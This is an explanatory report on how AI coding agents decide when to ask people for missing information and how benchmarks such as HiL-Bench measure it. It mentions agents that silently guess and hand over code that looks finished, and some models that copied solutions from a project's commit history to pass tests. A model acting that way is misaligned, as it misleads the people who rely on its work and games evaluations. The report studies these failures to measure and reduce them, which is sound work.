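# When AI coding agents should ask humans for help, and how benchmarks measure it

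## What asking for help means for a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software task over many steps, reading files, running commands and editing code. People describe these tasks in ordinary prose, which often leaves out information the agent needs. Help-seeking means deciding during a task whether to ask a person for information and what to ask.

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) mentions a typical gap in a specification, which omits the fallback value a parser needs when parsing fails. Suppose the parser reads version numbers from file names in a company's release tool. The agent finds the parser and writes the branch for valid input, but the branch for invalid input also needs a return value.

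The agent can investigate. A search turns up two older parsers in the same package, one of which returns an empty string on failure and the other "0.0.0". These don't settle what the new parser should return. *SWE-Clar* (2026), an evaluation in which agents question a simulated client, instructs its agents to treat existing code as evidence of what the client wants from the new code, not as proof. The agent can also assume, in which case it writes "0.0.0" and moves on. The code runs, and any test the agent writes will confirm the choice, because the test rests on the same assumption. Or the agent can ask, and the ticket's author replies in a few seconds that the value should be null, since another script treats "0.0.0" as a real release. Finally, the agent can stop and report that it cannot finish without the value.

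If the repository had settled the matter, asking would have wasted the author's time. When reviewers at the AI company OpenAI audited a set of coding tasks for *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, they distinguished true underspecification from ambiguity that a reader can resolve using nearby code and conventions. A task is underspecified when its description omits or blurs something needed to complete it correctly. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard as missing information that would keep even an expert from a successful solution. The fallback value meets that standard, but the location of the parser's file does not, because the agent can find it by searching. *Ambig-SWE* accordingly classes file locations as redundant information when an agent asks for them.

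### From a tool call to a person

The language model inside an agent only produces text. A program called a scaffold gives the model its tools, a prompt and a limit on steps. To act, the model writes a tool call, which gives the name of a function and its arguments in a fixed format. The scaffold runs the function and adds the output to the text that the model reads next. *Diversity Empowers Intelligence* (2024) lists the usual functions for software work, which move through the code base, find relevant context, edit files and run tests. The scaffold in *SWE-agent* (2024), which several later benchmarks use, supplies a file viewer, an editor, a search system and a component that manages what stays in the model's context. Vijayvargiya and colleagues limited most of their models to 30 turns and two stronger ones to 100.

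A coding agent can have a tool for asking a person questions. In HiL-Bench, a benchmark that Trinh and colleagues built at the data company Scale AI, the function ask_human() takes a question as a string and returns the answer as a string. Commercial agents such as Claude Code ship with a comparable tool.

In a benchmark, a language model usually answers calls to that function, but in a company an engineer answers them over chat, and somebody has to build the connection. *A2H* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes one design, using the example of an agent that is repairing a leaking service and finds two configuration files, one for production and one for a trial deployment. The agent cannot tell which is active, so it pauses and sends a structured message with a summary and two options. A translation layer turns the message into a Slack card with two buttons. The engineer clicks one,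 the layer returns the choice as data, and the agent patches the chosen file. Because people take minutes or hours to answer, the system handles less urgent questions by saving the agent's state, suspending it and resuming it when the reply comes. The example is a staged demonstration, so it shows that the connection can work but provides little evidence of how often agents would use it well.

People don't always answer an agent's questions. Under *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a question asked mid-task comes with a set of options and a default that takes effect if nobody replies within a set time. The agent may still act on an assumption, but it will have shown that assumption to a person first.

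### Information, permission and handover

In *Human Tool*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) group the occasions when an agent turns to a person by what the agent lacks and the person has: information, authority or capability. They tested their system on travel planning and story writing with 32 participants, but the categories fit software well enough.

An agent that asks for the fallback value needs information that somebody else has, and a single reply can supply it. In other cases the agent needs permission. In the example from Liang and colleagues, the agent patches the file and is about to restart the production cluster. It can do this but lacks permission, so it waits for the engineer to reply "allow" or "deny". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends such approval gates before any irreversible action, such as deleting files or making a purchase. In a handover, the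 agent may have both the information and the permission but still be unable to do the work, so a person takes over the task and the agent does not have to get anything back.

Practical rules tend to run these together. The same guide offers a rule with three triggers, any one of which suffices:

Escalate if p(success) < τ, or the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds the budget.

Here p(success) is the agent's estimated chance of succeeding, and τ is a threshold that the developer picks. The second and third triggers are plainly about permission, but the first is ambiguous. An agent's chance of success may be low because a value is missing, which the ticket's author could supply in one sentence, or because the task is too hard for it, which calls for a more capable worker. Measuring help-seeking requires separating these two cases, because an agent that fails even with all the information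 it needs did not fail because it didn't ask a question.

The rest of this report covers agents' requests for information. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes some of the separate problems with approval prompts, which can come too often, be too technical, or arrive after the decision that mattered.

### Why the usual benchmarks do not register a question

Most evaluations of coding agents derive from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023). To build this benchmark, the researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub and filtered them down to 2,294 tasks. Each task pairs an issue, typically a bug report or feature request, with the change that resolved it. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and produces a patch.

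Evaluators score a patch mechanically, by applying it and running two groups of tests, which the agent never sees, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the developers' own fix is applied, so they check whether the patch solves the issue. The pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after that fix, so they check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. Every test in both groups must pass, so a partial repair scores the same as no valid patch, as *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out. Later benchmarks have added other programming languages, screenshots and longer tasks, as the survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) records, but tests are still the usual way to score patches.

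Suppose the parser task goes through this procedure, with a hidden test that expects null. One agent asks the author and writes null. Another guesses null because programmers often return it. A third saw the repository during training and reproduces the code from memory. All three submit the same patch and get the same score. Trinh and colleagues raise this problem for the agent that guesses. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that models that had seen the problems in training, like the third agent, were more likely to succeed because they had the extra information needed to pass underspecified tests.

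A wrong guess can also go undetected if no test covers bad input. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports that 29.6% of passing patches behaved differently from the developers' own fixes under additional generated tests. Different behaviour is not always an error, but many of these patches could contain unnoticed assumptions.

These scores also don't measure how well an agent asks for help because the agent in an ordinary benchmark has nobody to ask, so the benchmark's maintainers treat a gap in a task as a defect and try to remove it. OpenAI hired 93 developers to screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and they flagged 38.3% for underspecified descriptions. In one of these tasks, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, someone reports that the library ignores a certain parameter and asks whether they have missed something. To pass, an agent must add a deprecation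 warning (a notice that the parameter will disappear) in the exact words that the developers chose in a later discussion, which the agent cannot read. OpenAI calls the task nearly impossible, and it is for an agent working alone, but an agent with access to one of those developers could have finished it after a question or two. OpenAI discarded cases like this to produce the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and so removed many of the cases in which asking would have mattered most.

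In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) added missing information to the task descriptions. Each of the 1,865 tasks comes with a list of requirements and, where needed, the names of the classes and functions that the tests expect. Deng, Da and colleagues state that they evaluate whether a model can implement a change from detailed instructions, not whether it can resolve ambiguity. That is reasonable to measure, but the score would be misleading as a forecast of how an agent will handle a vague ticket. OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks and estimated that about 30% were broken, some because the prompt still omits requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer.

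One more convention affects what a guess is worth. Because agents behave differently from run to run, evaluators often report pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of k independent runs. Take four tasks and three runs each:

| Task | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | pass | yes |
| B | fail | pass | fail | yes |
| C | fail | fail | fail | no |
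| D | pass | fail | pass | yes |

The agent passes 6 of 12 runs, so its average pass@1 is 50%. Its pass@3 is 75% because it solves three of the four tasks at least once. Deng and colleagues report pass@1, and Trinh and colleagues report pass@3.

Pass@3 raises the scores of agents that guess at random, because only one of three runs has to succeed. If the parser's fallback has three plausible values and the agent picks one at random each time, it is right in a third of its runs but has about a 70% chance (1 − (2/3)³) of being right at least once in three. With two such gaps in the same task, the chance falls to about 30%. An agent that makes the same guess every time gains nothing from the extra runs. To detect silent guessing, a benchmark that uses pass@3 therefore needs gaps with many possible answers or several gaps per task, and HiL-Bench has both.

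### Too few questions and too many

When an agent asks too little, the person receives code that looks finished, and nothing in the patch marks "0.0.0" as a guess. Whoever wrote the ticket may catch it in review. Otherwise the other script picks up a release that does not exist, and whoever investigates has to start from the symptom. In a Scale AI blog post about *HiL-Bench*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) trace the same path from a misread requirement to a wrong implementation to a failed deployment. The paper by Trinh and colleagues also calls this behaviour a key driver of a failure rate above 90% in companies' pilot projects with agents. Their experiments do not test that claim, and pilots can fail for many other reasons.

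Asking too many questions takes up people's attention. *CONTRA* (2026) describes agents that ask questions already answered by the requirements or an earlier exchange, or questions unrelated to the task. Surplus questions can also hurt the agent's own work. According to *Asking What Matters* (2026), they bring irrelevant or unusable material into the model's context, which offsets whatever the extra answers add. Trinh and colleagues say that an agent that asks fifty questions per task would be slower than doing the job by hand, though they give no timings.

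Users notice right away when an agent asks a needless question, but they notice late or never when it fails to ask a question it should have asked. User complaints are therefore a poor guide to which error an agent makes more often.

How much a question disrupts work also depends on what else the person has to do. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of two coding agents that work for the same person. One is building a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. The other is writing a checkout page and needs to know whether customers may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both have stopped, and the person can answer only one at a time. The paper counts the interruption, the time spent answering and the delay to each unfinished task separately. If the time zone is recorded somewhere in the repository, the first agent's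 question may delay the second agent unnecessarily. While waiting, each agent can write code that does not depend on the answer, or keep searching and withdraw its question if it finds the answer first. The person then loses only the moment of interruption.

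## How the decision to ask can be modelled

A question is worth asking when the answer is likely to prevent a larger loss than asking causes. Decision theorists call the prevented loss the value of information, and since the 1960s have used it to decide whether a test or an expert's opinion is worth paying for. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this calculation to language-model agents, which can either question the user or commit to an action.

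### Four readings of one requirement

Suppose a ticket asks a coding agent to build a monthly export of "active customers". The phrase could mean customers who logged in that month, customers who paid that month, customers with a running contract, or everyone who has not closed their account. The agent assigns the same probability to each of the four readings. If it builds the wrong export, an engineer will need four hours to fix it. A colleague could clarify the phrase in ten minutes.

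An agent that guesses will be wrong three times in four, so guessing costs 0.75 × 240 = 180 minutes on average. Asking costs 10 minutes. The answer is therefore worth 180 minutes, the net gain is 170, and the agent should ask. Changing one number at a time shows how far each would have to move to reverse that choice:

| Number that changes | Starting value | Guessing becomes the better choice |
|---|---|---|
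| Colleague's time | 10 minutes | above 180 minutes |
| Rework after a wrong guess | 240 minutes | below about 13 minutes |
| Chance that the likeliest reading is right | 25% | above about 96% |
| Chance that the colleague knows the answer | 100% | below about 6% |

All of this assumes the answer would change what the agent builds. If every customer in the database meets all four definitions, the answer has no value, however unsure the agent was.

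Dong and colleagues write the rule in a general form. Let b stand for the probabilities that the agent assigns to the possible readings, and V(b) for the expected result of the best action it can take given those probabilities. A question q can bring several answers y, each with probability p(y), and each answer would change b into new probabilities b_y. Then:

VoI(q) = Σ p(y) · V(b_y) − V(b)

The agent computes this for every candidate question and subtracts the cost c. If the highest result is above zero, it asks that question; otherwise it acts. In the example, V(b) is −180 minutes and V(b_y) is 0 for every answer. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) restates the standard result that perfect information never has negative value before its cost is subtracted. This holds because an ideal decision maker can always ignore what it has learned. Language models cannot always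 ignore the answers they get, so unnecessary questions can hurt their work.

The rule also explains why a fixed confidence threshold works badly. If L is the time needed to redo the work after a wrong guess and c is the time lost to a question, asking is worthwhile when the agent's confidence in its best guess is below 1 − c/L. For the export, that threshold is about 96%. It would be 50% if a mistake took only 20 minutes to repair, and 99.6% if it took 40 hours. Dong and colleagues tested this by mixing an animal-guessing game, worth 1 point, with medical diagnosis, worth 10. With 0.01 points deducted per question, their rule scored 14.14 and the best fixed threshold scored 11.49. They call the method parameter-free because it has no threshold to tune, but it still needs values for a wrong answer and an interruption. The researchers supplied these values in their experiments, which also covered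 flights and shopping but not programming, whereas an agent working on a real ticket would have to estimate them.

Rao and Daumé (2018) had earlier used the same idea in *Learning to Ask Good Questions* to rank clarifying questions on technical help forums by their expected value of perfect information. For each question, they multiplied the probability of each possible answer by the usefulness of the post with that answer added, then summed the products. In one of their examples, a person needs help setting environment variables on Ubuntu. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question because the person can answer it and the answer matters. The person could give the make of their wifi card just as easily, but it would probably be useless. Asking whether the machine runs one exact release and kernel would most likely get a "no", which rules out very little.

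The system learned both the probabilities and the usefulness from about 77,000 posts with a question and a reply. Its formula does not account for the drawbacks of asking, so it can be used to rank questions but not to decide whether even the top one is worth asking. There is also not always a single best question. Pairs of experts who judged 500 of the posts barely agreed on which question was best (0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), though each expert usually found the other's favourite acceptable.

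### Searching first and asking late

A coding agent can also read the code before it asks, without taking any of the colleague's time. Suppose a search takes the equivalent of two minutes and has a 40% chance of settling what "active" means. Searching first then takes 2 + 0.6 × 10 = 8 minutes on average, compared with 10 for asking straight away. If the chance were only 10%, searching first would take 11 minutes on average, so the agent should ask at once.

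A search often turns up evidence that doesn't fully answer the question. For example, the agent might find an old export that counts paying customers, and raise the probability of that reading from 25% to 70%. Guessing would still lose 0.3 × 240 = 72 minutes on average, far more than asking would, so the agent should ask rather than treat the export as conclusive.

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues report that the two Claude Sonnet models explored the repository first and then asked only about what they could not find there. Deepseek-v2 and Qwen 3 Coder asked immediately, and some of their questions were about details already in the code. The Claude models gained about as much information from roughly four questions per task as Deepseek-v2 did from about five and Qwen 3 Coder did from about six.

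Exploring can also help an agent find gaps that aren't apparent from the task description. Elfeki and colleagues tested this on the half of HiL-Bench in which agents write database queries. When Claude Opus 4.6 could inspect the database, it resolved 61% of the hidden gaps by asking, compared with 11% when it had only the task description. The drop was smallest for contradictions, which often appear in the description itself. An agent that asks all its questions before exploring will miss most other kinds of gaps.

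Waiting has a price too, because the agent may be building on a guess in the meantime. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this through commitment, C(t), the share of the agent's actions up to time t that depend on the missing information:

VoI(t) ≤ VoI(0) · (1 − C(t))

If half of the agent's actions on the export already depend on a guess, an answer that was worth 180 minutes at the start is now worth at most 90. Asking takes 10 minutes, so it is still better than carrying on, but it can no longer prevent the whole loss.

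To measure the effect of timing, the researchers withheld information from 84 task variants and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of actions. On short tool-use tasks where the goal was unclear, pass@3 was 0.78 with an answer at 10%, 0.50 at 30% and 0.39 at 70%, about the same as with no answer (0.40). The decline was more gradual on 18 variants of SWE-Bench Pro tasks. When the missing information was an input, such as which data to use, pass@3 fell from 1.00 with an early answer to 0.75 with a very late one, compared with 0.63 with none. On these coding tasks, answers at 90% led to better results than no answer for every type of missing information, although the paper's abstract warns that late clarification is worse than never asking. The samples are small, and agents that received the missing input at 10% scored higher than agents that had it from the start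 (0.83), which is probably noise.

### Asking as one action among many

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) represents searching, asking and building in a single model. It describes an agent that acts step by step without seeing everything that matters. For a coding task, its parts are as follows.

The state is everything that determines how the task will turn out: the repository, the work done so far, and what the ticket's author wants. The agent can see the files it has opened but not what the author wants. Its actions are to read a file, run a command, edit code, ask a question or submit the patch. Every action produces an observation, such as a file's contents, a test result or a reply, and some actions, such as edits, also change the state. The reward is the value of the finished work minus a penalty for questions asked and time taken. The agent's belief is the set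 of probabilities it assigns to the possible states, which it revises after every observation. A policy is a rule that picks the next action from what the agent has observed so far.

The value of a belief then follows from the values of the beliefs that it can lead to:

V(b) = max over actions a of [ r(b, a) + Σ p(o | b, a) · V(b′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward, o is an observation, and b′ is the belief after observing o. A search has a small negative reward and may improve the belief, while a question has a larger negative reward but may improve the belief more. The earlier rule is the special case in which the agent asks one question and must then act.

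Looking only one question ahead can mislead an agent. Suppose a task has three gaps, the agent has a 5% chance of guessing each one correctly, and the task counts as solved only if all three are right. Guessing everything succeeds about once in 8,000 attempts. One answer from a human raises the chance to 0.25%, which hardly seems worth ten minutes of a person's time, but three answers raise it to 100%. An agent that looks only one question ahead would therefore never ask. Dong and colleagues look one question ahead, which is reasonable for their tasks but would be risky where several gaps must all be filled.

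*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) models only the conversation that comes before the work. The state consists of the true task, the user's current idea of it, and the dialogue, but the agent sees only the dialogue. At each turn the agent sends a message or commits. In a separate thread, it ranks 15 candidate tasks, including the true one, so that the researchers can track its belief. The reward is 1.5 times a score for how high the true task ranks, minus 0.02 per turn. Moving the true task up one place adds about 0.11, so another turn is worthwhile if its expected gain is more than about a fifth of a place. Although the penalty per turn is small, GPT-5.4 committed after an average of one to two and a half turns in shopping, office work and programming.

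### How agents reach the decision in practice

Nobody can list the possible states of a software project, so agents use cruder means. The simplest is an instruction in the prompt. In *LHAW* (2026), a method for removing information from tasks, the prompt tells agents to use a question tool for missing details but leaves it to them to judge whether anything is missing. Whoever writes such an instruction has to predict how a particular model will read it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues tried three wordings on models from 2024 and 2025, and counted how often each model asked about complete tasks or stayed silent on incomplete ones:

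| Model | Told it may ask: needless / missed | Told that asking is critical: needless / missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% / 44% | 3% / 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% / 81% | 36% / 10% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 30% / 31% | 4% / 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% / 57% | 93% / 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |

Under the stronger wording, which told models to ask more, only Claude Sonnet 4 both stayed silent on fewer incomplete tasks and asked about fewer complete ones. Claude Sonnet 3.5 stayed silent on far fewer incomplete tasks but began to ask about many complete ones. For Llama, a drop in one kind of error was mostly offset by a rise in the other. Deepseek asked less often.

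Newer agents also respond differently to the same instruction. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) told commercial coding agents that they must ask or fail the task. OpenAI's Codex went from 7% to 53% pass@3 on HiL-Bench tasks, while Claude Code reached only 12%. Claude Code responded more when the researchers removed a clause that let it stay silent whenever it thought the codebase held the answer. Every HiL-Bench task is missing information, however, so these gains do not show whether the agents would avoid asking when a task is complete.

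In another approach, the agent puts a number on its uncertainty and asks when that number passes a threshold. The number has to match the real chance of error and reflect doubt about the request, not the difficulty of the work. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, has the model report doubt about the request separately from the difficulty of the work, and lets only the former trigger a question. On simulated household tasks, half of them underspecified, this scored 73% higher than a prompt that elicits a single confidence figure, on a measure that penalises both needless and missed questions. Matsnev lists overconfidence as the main limitation of such self-reports; an agent whose reported uncertainty always stays below the threshold never asks.

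Developers can instead measure uncertainty by having the model write several programs for one request and checking whether they behave differently. But a bug in one program can also cause a difference, and the programs can agree because they all make the same assumption. *CONTRA* compares several such methods on 419 incomplete programming requests and 80 complete ones, and lists the questions that each incomplete request calls for. With GPT-5-mini, a method based on disagreement between programs found 37% of the listed questions, but only 14% of the questions it asked were on the list. Repeated sampling also takes a lot of compute on a long task, since the agent has to generate extra samples at every step.

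Some designs use a separate component to look for gaps. *Ask or Assume* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 69.4% of underspecified SWE-bench Verified tasks when one agent looked for gaps and another wrote the code, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. The advantage may not carry over to other tasks. On the requests in *CONTRA*, the same design found 24% of the listed questions on average across four models, compared with 19% for a plain prompt, but a smaller share of the questions it asked were on the list.

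*CONTRA*'s own component comes closer to the value-of-information rule, because it tests whether an answer would change what the program outputs. It drafts a question with two plausible answers, has the model write three programs for each answer, and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question if the two groups give different outputs on at least one input. A group's output counts only if at least two of its three programs agree on it. After further filtering, the component found 38% of the listed questions, and 45% of those it asked were on the list. The check does not measure how much a difference matters, so a question that affects only the order of rows in an export passes as easily as one that determines whether half the customers are left out.

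Finally, developers can train a model to decide when to ask. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model to favour questions that are relevant to the task and that users can answer. With this model's questions, a coding agent solved as many tasks as it did with GPT-5's, using three questions per task instead of five. Developers choose the example tasks and the reward before training, and these determine what the model learns (a later section covers reward design). If the training tasks nearly always lack information the agent needs, or the simulated user answers any number of questions without objecting, the model will learn habits that suit the simulation.

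The choice of reward matters because the amount of information an answer provides is different from its value. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) trains agents to ask when a question should both reduce uncertainty about the user's goal and improve the actions that follow. The second condition is necessary because resolving four equally likely readings of a request yields two bits of information whether a mistake would waste four hours or four minutes.

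Training an agent to ask questions often is also not enough. *CLEAT* (2026), another training method, produced an agent that asked questions in response to 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether to ask for 84% of all instructions, vague and clear. Agents using other methods in the comparison asked about as often but were much less accurate in judging whether to ask.

### Gaps that the agent does not notice

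The value-of-information rule uses the agent's own probabilities. Suppose the agent takes "active customers" to mean paying customers and never considers another reading, so it gives that reading a probability of 100%. It then calculates that guessing carries no expected loss, so an answer would have no value. Under the rule it goes ahead, although the real expected loss is still 180 minutes. Even if asking took none of the colleague's time, the net value of asking would be zero, and under the rule in Dong and colleagues the agent acts unless the net value is above zero.

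Most tests of the theory avoid this difficulty by supplying the possible answers. Dong and colleagues gave their agents a list of 100 animals or 15 diseases, and Dai and colleagues always included the true task among the candidates. A coding agent gets no such list and has to think of the other readings itself. Even with a list, models can be confident in a wrong choice. Dai and colleagues sort outcomes by whether the agent chose correctly and whether it was confident. This separates "confidently wrong" agents from "honestly uncertain" ones, and only the latter have a reason to ask. The largest Qwen3.5 model was confidently right more often than the smallest, but also confidently wrong more often.

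Noticing a gap and acting on it are therefore separate abilities, and HiL-Bench shows failures of both. Elfeki and colleagues describe some agents that hold a wrong belief and detect no gap, and others that register considerable uncertainty but make the error anyway. Both kinds submit a wrong patch without asking, so the difference shows only in their written reasoning, if anywhere. The remedy depends on which failure occurred. An agent that writes "the ticket does not define active" and then picks a definition may respond to a lower threshold for asking or a firmer instruction. Lowering the threshold will not help an agent that never noticed a second interpretation; that agent first has to be prompted to look for other interpretations.

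There is some evidence that models find more gaps when they are made to look for them. Given a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 asked only 15% of the listed questions in *CONTRA*. When made to propose questions repeatedly, it recovered most of the list in about four rounds, and the other three models did similarly well. So the models could think of the questions but did not do so while writing code. However, the proposals also included many useless questions, and listing every conceivable question does not show that a model can tell which gaps are real. The large effect of the mandate on Codex is also ambiguous. The instruction may have led the agent to ask questions it was holding back, or to look for gaps it would otherwise have missed.

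A developer can estimate how much time searching for gaps would save, even though the agent cannot. If one in ten tickets in past projects had a gap like the one in the export, failing to ask loses an average of 0.1 × 180 = 18 minutes per ticket. A routine check that finds half of those gaps would save up to 9 minutes per ticket, minus the time spent on the questions that follow. The estimate is based on records of earlier mistakes, so it does not depend on how confident the agent is about the current ticket.

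## How tasks with hidden blockers are built

To test whether an agent notices gaps, researchers have to know where the gaps are. Real tickets don't list what they leave out, so researchers usually take a complete task, make it incomplete on purpose and record what they changed. *LHAW* automates the removal. For HiL-Bench, Trinh and colleagues used trained annotators to do it by hand. The researchers call each gap a blocker, meaning information that is missing, ambiguous or contradictory and that the agent cannot work out alone.

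### Starting from tasks that models can solve

Half of HiL-Bench's 300 tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro and involve code in Python, Go, JavaScript or TypeScript. The other half come from BIRD, a benchmark in which the agent answers a question about a database by writing a SQL query. Each of these database tasks includes the database, files that describe its tables and columns, and a searchable store of business information.

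Trinh and colleagues chose SWE-Bench Pro over SWE-bench Verified because models had memorised many of the Verified problems. OpenAI gives the same advice in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). From both sources, they kept only tasks on which top models reach a pass@3 of about 90% when nothing is missing, so that failures on the incomplete versions would mostly reflect poor help-seeking rather than a lack of ability.

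SWE-Bench Pro added requirements and names to its task descriptions to remove ambiguity. HiL-Bench's annotators made the descriptions ambiguous again, but kept a record of the answers.

### From a complete task to a registered blocker

Annotators place three to five blockers in each task. In a software task, they can edit the problem statement or the code. In a SQL task, they can edit the question, the business information, the descriptions of tables and columns, or the data. The edited task must read like a real ticket, so annotators may not leave visible gaps such as "TODO".

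| | Software | SQL | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Blockers | 533 | 598 | 1,131 |
| Average per task | 3.55 | 3.99 | 3.77 |
| Missing information | 205 (38%) | 271 (45%) | 476 (42%) |
| Ambiguous request | 161 (30%) | 247 (41%) | 408 (36%) |
| Contradictory information | 167 (31%) | 80 (13%) | 247 (22%) |

Trinh and colleagues published 200 of the tasks and kept 100 private.

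In one example of a SQL task with missing information, the agent has to count the "quick pit stops" in motor racing but isn't told how short a quick stop is. An annotator creating this blocker has to make sure that no threshold appears in the question, the business information or the column descriptions.

One ambiguous software task requires the program to handle the epoch in version strings "appropriately". An epoch is a number at the front of a version, such as the first 1 in "1:2.4.0", and software treats a version with a higher epoch as newer, whatever numbers follow. The program could strip the epoch, convert it to a standard form or leave it for another component to handle. An annotator could create this blocker by replacing a precise rule with the word "appropriately".

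In one software task with contradictory requirements, a program attaches confidence ratings to the matches it finds between software products and known vulnerabilities. One requirement says to show only the strongest rating for each vulnerability, and another says to keep every rating that applies. An annotator could create this contradiction by leaving the original requirement unchanged and adding a plausible one that conflicts with it.

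The annotator then enters each blocker in the registry, the hidden list of a task's blockers. An entry has an identifier, a type, a description of the gap, the resolution, and a set of trigger questions, which are different ways an agent might ask about it. Trinh and colleagues print their examples without resolutions, so the resolutions and questions in this table are invented:

| Type | Description | Resolution | One trigger question |
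|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | The question counts quick pit stops but sets no limit on their duration | Under 22.4 seconds | What is the longest duration that counts as a quick pit stop? |
| Ambiguous | Several consistent ways of handling epochs fit the requirement | Ignore the epoch when comparing versions, but keep it in the output | Should version comparisons take the epoch into account? |
| Contradictory | Two requirements disagree about which confidence ratings to show | Keep every rating, strongest first | Should the output include all confidence ratings or only the highest? |

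The description must not reveal the resolution. Trigger questions must make sense on their own, address the gap itself rather than a related issue, and never mention hidden tests or the benchmark.

The boundary between the types is not always clear. In one example that Trinh and colleagues list as ambiguous, one requirement is that updates to a default-country setting must change the interface, and another is that the program must ignore non-empty updates once the component has loaded. These requirements could equally be labeled contradictory, so the share of each type depends partly on how annotators label such cases.

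After that, an automated pipeline runs mechanical checks. For a software task, the patch that introduces the blockers must apply cleanly, and the reference solution must pass the hidden tests. The project's commit history, its record of past changes, must also be squashed into one entry so that the agent cannot look up the original fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied solutions from the commit history. For a SQL task, the reference query must return at least one row, because otherwise any mistaken query that returned nothing would count as correct.

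Each task also goes through five or six rounds of review by independent auditors, who check the blockers, the registry and how realistic the task is. They send faulty tasks back for revision or discard them.

### What makes a blocker acceptable

Every blocker has to meet seven criteria and is rejected if it fails any of them. In the table below, the examples for the first four criteria come from Trinh and colleagues, and the examples for the other three are invented.

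| Criterion | Requirement | A blocker it would reject |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | The gap could plausibly arise at work | Someone has arbitrarily renamed functions in the standard library |
| Criticality | Without the answer, the result is wrong or unusable | Should the error message have a warning emoji? |
| Objectivity | There is one exact resolution | The registry says "use an appropriate separator" without naming one |
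| Vast search space | The agent cannot find the answer by guessing or by a long search | How many times should the program retry? (Most developers would try 3) |
| Independence | Resolving one blocker does not reveal another | One blocker hides the limit for "quick" stops and another the limit for "slow" ones, defined as all the rest |
| No contamination | The resolution exists only in the registry | The threshold is gone from the question but still appears in a column description |
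| Non-contrived | The gap grows out of the existing task | The pit-stop query must also produce a file with a secret company code in its name |

Most of these criteria prevent a specific measurement error. If two blockers were not independent, for example, one question could resolve both, and the agent would get credit for noticing a gap it had missed. Objectivity is needed so that evaluators can write a test for the answer.

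The requirement for a vast search space is harder to reconcile with realism, because people often leave values out of tickets expecting a competent developer to fill them in. For missing information, Trinh and colleagues want values such as an exact colour code or a timeout in milliseconds. For ambiguous and contradictory blockers, they require only several plausible readings and no basis for choosing between them. That rule is much weaker, since an agent that guesses between two conflicting requirements will be right half the time.

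### Two automated checks

Trinh and colleagues run reference models on each task to test whether the blockers work as intended. In the necessity check, the models attempt the task without ask_human(), the tool for asking questions, and may solve it at most 5% of the time. In the sufficiency check, the models receive every resolution at the start (the full-information condition), and at least one model must succeed close to 90% of the time. Scale AI's leaderboard page, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, lists this threshold as 85%.

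The checks are useful because they don't rely on an annotator's opinion of what is guessable. If models keep solving the pit-stop task without asking, the threshold must be available somewhere or easy to guess. If they still fail when given the threshold, something else is wrong with the task.

The necessity check also filters out tasks that an agent could solve too often by guessing between the two sides of each contradiction. An agent that guesses at random on three such blockers gets all three right in 12.5% of runs, which is too often for the task to pass. With four blockers the rate is about 6%, still slightly too high, and with five it is about 3%. A single blocker that is practically impossible to guess brings the rate near zero, however easy the others are.

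Models' guesses are not random, though. If all the reference models default to showing only the strongest confidence rating, and the registry's answer is to keep every rating, they will fail each time and the blocker will look impossible to guess. A later model with the opposite default could get it right without asking. So the necessity check shows that these particular models could not get past the blockers, which is a slightly weaker result than showing that no agent could.

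The sufficiency check has a similar limit. It requires only one model to solve each task, which shows that the task is solvable but not that the other models can solve it.

### Gaps that appear during the work

Trinh and colleagues want agents to come across blockers as they work, a property they call progressive discovery. In one of their SQL examples, the question asks the agent to filter by "overall" rating. The agent can discover the ambiguity only by opening the database, which has seven columns with similar labels and no indication of which one holds the overall rating.

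The pit-stop task is different because a careful reader will notice at once that "quick" has no definition. But the definition could be in the business information, so the agent has to look there before it knows that only a person can supply it.

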